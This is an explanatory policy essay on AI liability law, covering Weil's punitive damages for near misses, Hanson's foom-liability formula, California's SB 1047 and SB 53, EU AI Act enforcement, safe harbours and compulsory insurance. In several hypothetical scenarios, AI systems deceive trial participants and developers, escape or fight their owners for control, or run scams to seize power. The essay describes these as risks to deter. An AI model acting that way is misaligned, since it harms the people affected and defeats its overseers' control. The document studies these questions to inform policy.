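0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

The court therefore awards $2 billion in punitive damages, which gives each participant $20 million on top of her $100,000. A developer that expected such awards would count the full $2 billion as a cost of deploying the system.

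Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for dividing the money among the victims:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages. CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. If that total is $10 million, each participant's share is one hundredth.

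The last fraction adjusts for how closely her injury is related to the catastrophe. EP measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against her kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable harms. Every participant in the trial suffered the same kind of harm, so the fraction is 1 and can be ignored.

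Suppose instead that half of the $10 million of harm came from the system leaking medical records. Better protection for the records would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so let EP be 0.2 for the leaks and 1 for the deception, which makes the average 0.6. The victims of the deception would share $1.67 billion and the victims of the leaks $333 million. The developer still pays $2 billion, but each dollar of harm from deception costs it five times as much as a dollar of harm from leaks, so it has more reason to work on the deception, which could lead to a catastrophe.

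The jury would have to estimate N as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or released the system. Hindsight could make the system look too dangerous, because there has been an accident, or too safe, because everyone now knows that it did not destroy anything and it is probably out of service. Weil suggests that testers estimate the chance that the system could cause a particular disaster, and then the chance that it would if it could. If those were 10% and 2%, the risk from that scenario would be 0.2%. Adding up such scenarios gives a minimum for N, since the testers will not have thought of everything. Experts disagree about whether the testers' figures would be accurate enough.

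The $2 billion award makes the developer bear the whole risk only if the lawsuit was certain to happen. But the system might never cause a near miss, or its victims might never discover that an AI was responsible, or they might prefer not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive said that his company would not pursue legal action over OpenAI's break-in, according to eNCA. If a risky deployment leads to a near miss that reaches court only 5% of the time, a developer that faces a $2 billion award expects to pay only $100 million. To make it expect to pay $2 billion, the award has to be

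$2 billion ÷ 0.05 = $40 billion.

Weil's formula gives this result if CT is the harm one would have expected beforehand. A 5% chance of $10 million of harm is an expected harm of $500,000, so the participants' actual losses are 20 times CT, and their punitive damages are 20 times $2 billion. Weil suggests that a jury could estimate CT by adding up the harm the system did. Here that would give $10 million and reduce the award to $2 billion, which is too little.

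A developer may also be unable to pay a $40 billion award, which is $400 million per participant and twice the most insurance Trout thinks one company could buy. If the developer has only $20 billion, its expected payment is 5% of that, or $1 billion, which is half the expected harm.

The scheme therefore works only if near misses that reach court are common enough, compared with catastrophes, for the developer to pay each award. Weil says that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with a harm 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable one, but that with only 10 they would probably not deter the most extreme risks. If a company could pay $20 billion, 1,000 near misses would cover a loss of $20 trillion, more than the $14.2 trillion bill for a million deaths. Ten would cover $200 billion, or about 14,000 deaths. Extinction, at $114 quadrillion, would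 require more than five million near misses. The near misses need not happen, since a developer that expects to pay for them may take enough care to prevent them, but it has to believe that they are likely. Weil does not know how common they will be. If there were strong reasons to expect few of them, he would consider a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers need approval before releasing a model.

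### Hanson's fixed formula

In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson had already proposed extra damages for near misses. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, hides what it is doing and escapes its owners' control. Hanson worries less about this than many people do, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and cost little if it was not. He reasoned that a foom disaster would require so many things to go wrong that there should be many near misses for each disaster. For instance, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape but be unable to do much damage.

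Hanson would apply strict liability, require insurance, and set the damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the developer owes and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum of money and F is a number greater than 1, and lawmakers would choose both. In this formula N is a count, from zero to eight, of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
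- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Hanson leaves M and F open. Suppose that M is $10 million, F is 5, and the clinical trial case meets three conditions, because the system acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and deceived people. Then

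D = ($10 million + $10 million) × 5³ = $2.5 billion,

which is close to Weil's figure. If F were 2, the developer would owe only $160 million. If F were 5 and the system met all eight conditions, the developer would owe $7.8 trillion, which no company could pay.

The jury no longer has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but lawmakers in effect estimate it when they choose F. Developers would at least know the rule beforehand. Because of M, even an accident that does almost no damage can also lead to a large award. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, said he could see the rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

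Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions the same weight, and several of them are matters of degree. A jury deciding whether a system was "sort of" improving itself would still be using its own judgement. He prefers to aim directly at the size of the risk, however roughly. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested, as a compromise, that researchers look for a simple formula that comes close to Weil's results. Weil thought this would be very valuable and that a legislature could require juries to use the formula, but he doubted that anyone knew enough to write it yet.

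### What American law would have to change

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil describes recklessness as roughly extreme negligence, in which the danger clearly outweighed any reason for taking the risk. A developer that took reasonable care would not meet that test, so under current law the victims of the clinical trial would probably receive no punitive damages.

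Economists have criticised this requirement for a long time. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that courts should use punitive damages to make up for the victims who do not sue, regardless of how blameworthy the defendant was. Courts did not adopt the idea, and Weil does not expect them to be more receptive to his. One reason may be that many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval, and it seems unfair to express disapproval of someone who was careful. A state legislature could remove the requirement by statute.

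The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court reviewed an award of $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had treated a customer badly. It held that the punitive damages violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, and said that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be lawful. Weil's $2 billion is 200 times the compensation in his example. At nine to one, the most the court could add would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the expected loss. If the award had to be $40 billion, the ratio would be 4,000 to one.

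Courts have sometimes allowed high ratios of punitive to actual damages. In 1993, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, the Supreme Court let a $10 million punitive award stand on actual damages of $19,000. The main opinion took into account that the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. This seems to help Weil's case, since he also wants to charge for harm that could have happened.

But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. A smoker's widow had won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Court allowed juries to consider the danger to others when judging how badly the defendant behaved. It also explained that its earlier decisions letting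 potential harm justify a larger award had meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion is for potential harm to people who are not plaintiffs.

Weil hopes that legislation would solve the constitutional problem, because developers would then know in advance what they might have to pay, and fair warning is one of the Court's concerns. But a statute might not satisfy *Philip Morris*, where the Court was also concerned that a defendant cannot defend itself against the claims of people who are not in court. The Supreme Court would probably have to distinguish a charge for creating a risk from a punishment for injuring people outside the case. Until it does, developers can't be sure they would ever have to pay such an award, and the plan depends on their expecting to pay.

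Two other rules would cause trouble. First, a defendant is usually liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. Developers have publicly predicted that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes, but nobody could have predicted exactly how a particular system would do it, so the outcome depends largely on how general a description of the harm the judge accepts. Second, wrongful death awards leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil points out that a quick and painless extinction would leave no survivors, no hospital bills and no lost wages, so a court that took the rule literally would set damages at zero. He does not think a court would do this, but he would change the wrongful death statutes anyway.

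Legislation would also work faster, because judges have to wait for a case before they can announce a rule. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution, in *Liability for AI Harms*, that the important decisions about AI might come before the first lawsuits finish. But apart from a few statutes such as those on wrongful death, legislatures have almost always changed tort law to limit liability. Weil hopes that politicians considering a ban or a pause might regard liability as the moderate choice.

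Others now support parts of Weil's plan. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a fellow, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and wider use of punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. Lori Trahan's draft bill in Congress would also impose strict liability. Weil still considered the law inadequate in October 2026, when he published *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

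### Trout's objections, and the problem of hidden warnings

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's plan. Using punitive damages this way would be new, might be unconstitutional, and would affect all of tort law. Harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and without using all the available information. The signal to developers would be so indirect and unpredictable that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

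Weil concedes much of the point about novelty. He told AXRP that he knew of no earlier proposal to use tort law for uninsurable risks in general, because governments have usually dealt with them through rules, as they do for nuclear power. He agrees it would be odd to change punitive damages only for AI. But he expects a general change to have little effect outside AI, because safety regulation already displaces lawsuits in most other industries that could cause a catastrophe.

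Weil described two ways a suitable near miss might occur, besides the clinical trial. A system with limited goals might have no reason to avoid being caught after achieving them. Or a system might try to seize control, perhaps by running scams to raise money, and fail. Filan worried that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one probably would, so developers would still have to be careful. He admitted that some kinds of disaster might have no near misses.

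Weil responds to the objection about inconsistent courts by arguing that juries do not have to be accurate. They already put a price on pain, after hearing experts from both sides. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award, so juries' mistakes matter little if they are as likely to award too much as too little. Weil adds that regulators have to estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong, and also have to decide what companies should do about them.

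The argument about averages fails once awards approach the limit of what the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $30 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $20 billion would pay $10 billion in the first case and $20 billion in the second. It therefore expects to pay $15 billion, only three-quarters of the right amount. The developer benefits fully when an award is too low, but its assets cap what it pays when an award is too high.

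Weil's wish for a clear statute partly answers the objection about lawyers, because developers would at least know what they were trying to avoid. But a developer that faces a possible $20 billion award gains as much from lawyers who halve its chance of losing as from engineers who halve its chance of a near miss. Only the engineers' work makes anyone safer, and sometimes not by much. They might stop a model from making small, embarrassing mistakes without changing what it would do given a chance to cause a catastrophe. The developer would then face fewer lawsuits, but everyone else would lose the warning that those mistakes provided.

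Weil told AXRP that this possibility worries him, but his formula guards against it. In the clinical trial example, suppose the developer halves the chance of a near miss from 5% to 2.5% and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. CT also halves, so the punitive award doubles from $40 billion to $80 billion, and the expected punitive payment stays at $2 billion. The developer saves only on compensatory damages. But Weil notes that a developer that eliminated compensable harms altogether would owe no punitive damages either.

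Another exception arises if the developer can't pay the whole award. A developer with $20 billion expects to pay $1 billion when the chance of a near miss is 5% and $500 million when it is 2.5%, so preventing small accidents becomes profitable even though the danger is the same. For this developer, the defence works only if near misses reach court at least 10% of the time, because below that rate the award exceeds $20 billion. Trout's objections about finding near misses, inaccurate awards and spending on lawyers therefore become more serious as the possible catastrophe grows.

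### What Weil concedes

Weil thinks liability should be the main tool for governing AI, but not the only one. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he argues that it will not produce enough safety research, because a company pays for its own discoveries about how to make AI safer but its competitors can use them too. He would add prizes, grants and other subsidies to encourage this research. Liability may also fail to stop companies from racing one another, so he would consider exempting them from competition law to let them share safety research and perhaps agree to slow down.

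Lawsuits are poorly suited to some harms, such as misinformation and election interference. A company might also publish details of a powerful model that help its rivals catch up, which might frighten another company into releasing a dangerous system too early. No court would hold the first company liable for the resulting harm, even though it made that harm more likely. Weil thinks this may justify direct regulation of companies that publish their models for anyone to download and modify.

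A developer might move to a country with weaker laws. It would still be liable to the people it harmed in the United States, but they could have trouble collecting if it kept its money elsewhere. Weil would like a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforced each other's judgments, though he admits this may not be feasible. Foreign governments might also steal a model, and a developer might be unable to prevent this even if it were liable for the consequences. Weil accepts that security rules and direct government help may be necessary for the most advanced models.

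Liability would also have little influence on governments. People can usually sue a government only if it consents, and officials respond more to politics than to damages paid from public funds. If the United States nationalised the leading AI companies, Weil's plan would lose most of its effect.

Weil concedes that a developer may release a system that seems safe given everything anyone could have known, and that it may still kill everybody. He told AXRP that no policy short of a ban would prevent that. He doubts that a ban could pass in the United States, and thinks that enforcing one around the world would be much harder than making companies pay.

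## The case for regulation first, with lawsuits as a supplement

Unlike Weil, who puts liability first, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. One reason is that no developer could pay for the largest harms. They also expect lawsuits to fail over many harms that a developer could easily pay for. They still want tort law to fill the gap until Congress regulates frontier AI, and to support the rules afterwards.

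Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, reach a similar conclusion in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). They argue that only rules set in advance are likely to make much difference to how firms test and protect their AI. They reason that companies facing more lawsuits will buy insurance, so insurers will largely decide which precautions are worth paying for. They expect insurers to set premiums by a company's size and industry, as most do when insuring against cyberattacks, because judging the safety of an AI system is too hard and expensive. A developer that made its models safer would then pay the same premium as before.

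### A cyberattack in court

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write a worm that freezes the tills of 200,000 small shops across the United States. Each shop loses $2,000, for a total of $400 million, which a large developer could pay. One victim, who owns a bakery in Ohio, wants to sue.

She first has to discover that an AI model wrote the worm, and the code may give no sign of it. A developer may have a record of the criminal's conversation with its model, but she doesn't know which developer to ask. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff warn that neither the victim of such an attack nor her insurer may ever learn what part AI played. Strict liability would not solve this, because she would still have to connect her loss to a particular company.

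Even if the police arrest the criminal and find the conversation on his laptop, the bakery owner must still show that the developer's failure made a difference. The developer will argue that the criminal would otherwise have used a rival's model or copied a worm from the internet. When van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case like this, they assume that the criminal could not have carried out the attack without the model, or with reasonable safeguards on it, but a real plaintiff would have to prove that.

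The developer will also argue that the criminal's act was unforeseeable and therefore broke the chain of causation. The bakery owner can answer that AI companies have publicly warned that criminals might misuse their models. But foreseeability is vague, and judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or hard to manage. Courts in Ohio and California might therefore disagree about whether the developer is liable for the same worm.

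If the judge lets the claim go ahead, a jury decides whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. According to Geistfeld, many tort scholars think that because AI systems are opaque, it will usually be infeasible to prove negligence or a defect. The jury would need experts to explain the technology, and many of the leading experts have close professional and social ties to AI companies.

Perhaps a second company adapted the model and weakened its safeguards, and a third hosted it. Each company will blame the others. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share of the damages and the jury can assign a share to the criminal, the jury might find the criminal 70% responsible, the second company 20% and the developer 10%. The developer would then owe the bakery owner $200.

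Few lawyers would take a complicated case for $200, or even for the full $2,000. The shop owners could try to sue as a group, but every state has its own tort law, so the court might have to apply dozens of different rules to the same attack.

The shop owners must overcome all of these obstacles to win. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone connects the worm to the model, a 50% chance that the court then treats the misuse as foreseeable, and a 50% chance that the jury then finds the developer careless. The shop owners would win one time in eight, and the developer would expect to pay $50 million for $400 million of harm. Multiplying the damages by eight would correct this, but would generally require a change in the law on punitive damages.

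The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design would also do little for the bakery owner, because it covers conduct by an AI agent that no user intended, and this user intended to spread the worm.

An engineered virus would remove some of these difficulties, because the families of the dead would have losses large enough to sue over. But investigators would have to trace the virus's origin before they could ask whether an AI had helped to design it, and the damages could far exceed what a developer could pay.

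A regulator does not have to prove any of this to order every developer to test whether its model will write computer worms. Van der Merwe and colleagues also favour rules for harms such as election interference, for which courts do not usually award compensation.

### Delay, optimism and missing records

Even a successful lawsuit may come too late for developers to learn much from it. A tort claim can take several years, and sometimes decades, to go from filing to final judgment. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, and the court will be ruling on safeguards that nobody uses any more.

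Most claims never reach a judgment, because both sides would rather settle than pay for a trial. A settlement may compensate the bakery owner, but no judge decides what the developer should have done, so other developers learn little about how much care the law requires. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, firms that are very unsure what a court will demand take too little care. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that slow courts have one advantage, since a company may take precautions to avoid years of litigation.

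Liability also relies on each firm's own estimate of the risk. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect something similar in AI, where the firms most eager to release a model may be the ones that most underestimate its dangers.

Suppose five developers could each release a similar model and earn $150 million from it. Each model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $200 million and nobody should release one. Each developer would have to pay for all the harm its model caused, but none of them knows the true risk. They estimate it at 1%, 1.8%, 2%, 2.2% and 3%. The average is right, and four of the five decide to wait. The developer that estimated 1% expects to pay only $100 million in damages, so it releases its model.

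Higher damages would help only if they were high enough to deter the most optimistic firm, but they would then also deter cautious firms from releasing models that were worth the risk. A rule for every developer does not depend on what each one believes. The regulator might be wrong too, and its mistake would affect all five firms at once, but one unusually optimistic company would not be enough to put the public at risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that careless practices at one company may spread because its competitors feel pressure to keep up.

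The third problem, which is specific to negligence, is that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for risks or writing them down. An engineer might propose testing how easily criminals could use her company's model to write worms. If the test goes badly and the company releases the model anyway, her report could become the bakery owner's best evidence that the company knew about the danger. If the company never runs the test, it avoids creating that evidence, but everyone loses information that might have prevented the harm.

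Developers have less incentive to skip a test if courts expect every careful developer to run it, since skipping it would then be evidence of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, have courts count those records as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem if courts also adopted Weil's punitive damages. The jury would no longer ask whether the developer had been careful, but it would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been. An internal report that put the chance at 2% could cost the developer far more than having no report, so a duty to test, enforced by a regulator, would still be useful.

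### The weaknesses of regulators

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that regulators would probably know much less than the companies they supervise. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. They would start by requiring companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests, so that the government could learn which precautions work. These requirements alone would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

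Rules can also fall behind the technology. Lawmakers often identify the most advanced models by the amount of computing power used to train them, because it is easy to measure. But if developers train an equally capable model with less computing power, it will fall below a fixed threshold. Politicians may also delay rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

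Companies can also capture an agency, gaining so much influence over it that it protects them instead of the public. They would find it harder to influence hundreds of judges in fifty states. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as a good reason to keep tort law alongside regulation, though they note that industries have long lobbied legislatures to limit lawsuits too.

Legislatures could also repair much of tort law by defining which kinds of misuse count as foreseeable, changing who has to prove what, setting out how developers and other companies share the damages, and specifying the precautions that reasonable care requires. These changes would help the bakery owner at several stages of her case, but they would not help her identify which model wrote the worm, and they would do little about a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe. The argument for regulation first is stronger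 on these two points, even for harms that a company could afford to pay for.

### California's two bills

California's legislature first passed a bill that combined safety rules with liability, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

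A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but its main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Schwarcz and Wolff quote State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, describing SB 1047 as "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 as more concerned with transparency. The table compares the two bills, using the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

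| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
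| Damages the Attorney General could seek | Compensatory and punitive | None |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine would matter little to a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, though the publicity might matter more.

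SB 1047 would also have directly addressed some of the bakery owner's problems. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to make sure people could trace harms to their models. A court deciding whether a developer had been careful could have considered how thoroughly the developer investigated and documented the risks, so good records might have helped its defence. The bill would have let courts disregard a corporate structure that a developer had unreasonably set up to avoid liability.

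Schwarcz and Wolff support California's decision to concentrate on reporting instead. The $1 million limit on penalties that they describe in SB 53, which holds even for incidents that kill more than 50 people, applies only to what the state can collect for violations of that law. SB 53 doesn't affect other legal remedies, so victims could still sue for their full losses. Developers' published plans might even help them, because a developer that broke its own safety promises would have trouble arguing that it had been careful.

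However, SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for failing to follow their published plans, and a vague plan carries less risk than a detailed one. The law also does not let the state block a release over an inadequate plan.

SB 53's incident reports may leave out the near misses that matter most to the liability debate. Losing control of a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model did something unrequested that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The SB 53 reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a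 victim could not get them through a records request.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The three states' laws require developers to disclose a good deal, but they are not the binding safety standards that van der Merwe and colleagues have in mind for the most dangerous models.

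### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union comes closer with its AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the large-scale risks their models create. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Christoph (2026) describes three increasingly severe powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can demand documents. It can then evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. Finally, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it from the market.

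The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, thousands of times the largest fine for one violation in California.

A European Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission says its first choice is technical discussions with providers, with its formal powers in reserve for cases where these are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

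The office may not have enough people to go much further. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. The regulators have broad legal powers but therefore depend heavily on what the companies tell them, a weakness that advocates of liability would expect.

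Companies can make supervision easier by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, but Meta had not when Christoph wrote in May. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. Signing does not protect a company from lawsuits, though some American proposals would offer such protection.

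### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows specified rules. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, considers two versions in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. In one, AI developers would accept a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration in return for immunity or firm limits on their liability. In the other, companies or a standards body would agree on best practices, and any developer that followed them would be protected. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices and risk being sued without that protection.

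Ball thinks the threat of unpredictable lawsuits could hold back AI, and points out that American law limits liability for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. He acknowledges that companies may gain too much influence over a central regulator, and that courts might gradually weaken a safe harbour based on best practices. He also accepts that liability alone does little to make companies guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. If so, a safe harbour would mainly weaken deterrence in cases like the worm, where the developer could pay.

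A safe harbour could also help with the missing records. If a developer earned immunity only by testing for dangers and disclosing the results, it would have a strong reason to look for those dangers.

Van der Merwe and colleagues oppose a broad, unconditional liability shield like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They consider a shield conditional on compliance more defensible, but warn that it would reduce companies' incentive to go beyond the rules. Safety practices might then stop improving while researchers still know little about how to make AI safe. Even without a shield, a developer can use its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which gives it some protection without removing the incentive to do better.

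Someone also has to decide whether a developer has earned its protection. Several American proposals would give this job to independent verification organisations, private bodies that compete to certify AI developers. The government would set the safety goals and license the organisations, which would design the technical tests. Supporters argue that private specialists could understand the technology better than an agency and update standards faster.

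Weil wrote in July that California's SB 813 would shield developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The legislature passed the bill on 30 August and sent it to Newsom for his signature, according to Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored it. Connecticut's new law offers a smaller reward through a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not make it immune. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials.

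Weil objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for the credit-rating agency that would give their securities the best grade, which gave the agencies an incentive to be generous. AI verifiers might compete for developers' business in the same way, especially if a pass also protected developers from lawsuits. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that was too lenient, but it would need the expertise it was trying to obtain from private firms to recognise one.

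This is a serious problem for voluntary schemes, where a developer can choose a lenient verifier or none at all. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fee. Weil would instead have insurers do the checking, because an insurer that approved a dangerous model would have to pay for some of the damage.

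## Compulsory insurance, bonds and shared funds

Insurers will check developers' safety only if developers buy insurance, and Shavell found that a company too poor to pay for its worst accidents has little reason to buy enough. Advocates of compulsory insurance therefore favor a financial responsibility rule, which would bar developers from operating unless they proved they could pay for the harm they might cause. Weil compares this to car insurance. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against the harm they do to others. Because insurers pay the claims, they fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

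### How compulsory cover changes a developer's choices

Suppose a start-up has almost no assets that a court could seize, and its AI system has a 3% chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm. Each year, monitoring the system would cost $300 million and research to find its hidden faults would cost $600 million. Each precaution would cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, preventing $1 billion of expected harm a year, so society would gain if the start-up paid for both. Without insurance, it will pay for neither, because a lawsuit could take almost nothing from it.

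Suppose the government requires the start-up to carry $40 billion of liability insurance, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. At a 3% risk, the premium is $1.2 billion a year, and it falls by $400 million for each percentage point of risk the start-up removes. Monitoring costs less than it saves in premiums and research costs more, so the start-up buys only the monitoring.

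| Precautions | Yearly risk | Premium | Cost of precautions | Total cost to the start-up | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | $1.2 billion | $0 | $1.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Monitoring | 2% | $0.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Monitoring and research | 1% | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |

The cost to society is the expected harm plus the cost of the precautions. The start-up would also pay for the research if it had to carry more than $60 billion of cover.

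The premium also affects whether the start-up releases the system. If the system earned $1 billion a year, the start-up would not release it, because running it would cost at least $1.1 billion. If it earned $1.5 billion, the start-up would release it and keep $400 million, even though the system would cost society at least $1.9 billion.

The example assumes that the insurer notices the monitoring and cuts the premium. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to set premiums by a company's size and industry instead. The start-up would then save nothing by monitoring its system, and a richer developer might become less careful once insured. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and could cause a $15 billion accident. Without insurance, it saves $150 million a year in expected damages for each percentage point of annual risk it removes, but with insurance at a flat premium it saves nothing.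 Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay.

Insurers can reduce moral hazard by making the customer bear part of each loss, inspecting its work, or refusing to cover it unless it takes certain precautions. They can also refuse to pay when a customer has been reckless, but that would leave the victims of the most reckless developers with nothing, so a compulsory scheme would probably have to forbid such refusals.

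Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard if the customer's incentives were already poor. A developer that can't pay for a disaster, or that underestimates the danger because it is racing its rivals, takes too little care even without insurance. Trout adds that crude pricing can also help. A premium based only on a company's size does not reward precautions, but it rises as the company releases more AI, which discourages the industry from releasing too much.

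Insurance also replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with the insurer's. In the example of the five developers, an insurer that knew the true risk would charge the most optimistic developer $200 million for cover. That developer expected to earn only $150 million, so it would not release its model. It might look for an equally optimistic insurer, but insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, which gives some protection.

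### What insurers will cover in late 2026

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, less than a hundredth of the $40 billion in the example. If a law required only $300 million of insurance, reducing the risk by a percentage point would save a developer $3 million a year, so it would not spend $300 million on monitoring to do so. But if a law required $40 billion and no insurer would sell that much, it would effectively ban every developer that could not put up the money itself.

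Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic's own insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

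Many insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. The most detailed account is *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS and sponsored by Fathom, the non-profit behind California's SB 813. More than 60 American insurers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and by April the regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. AIG has permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so.

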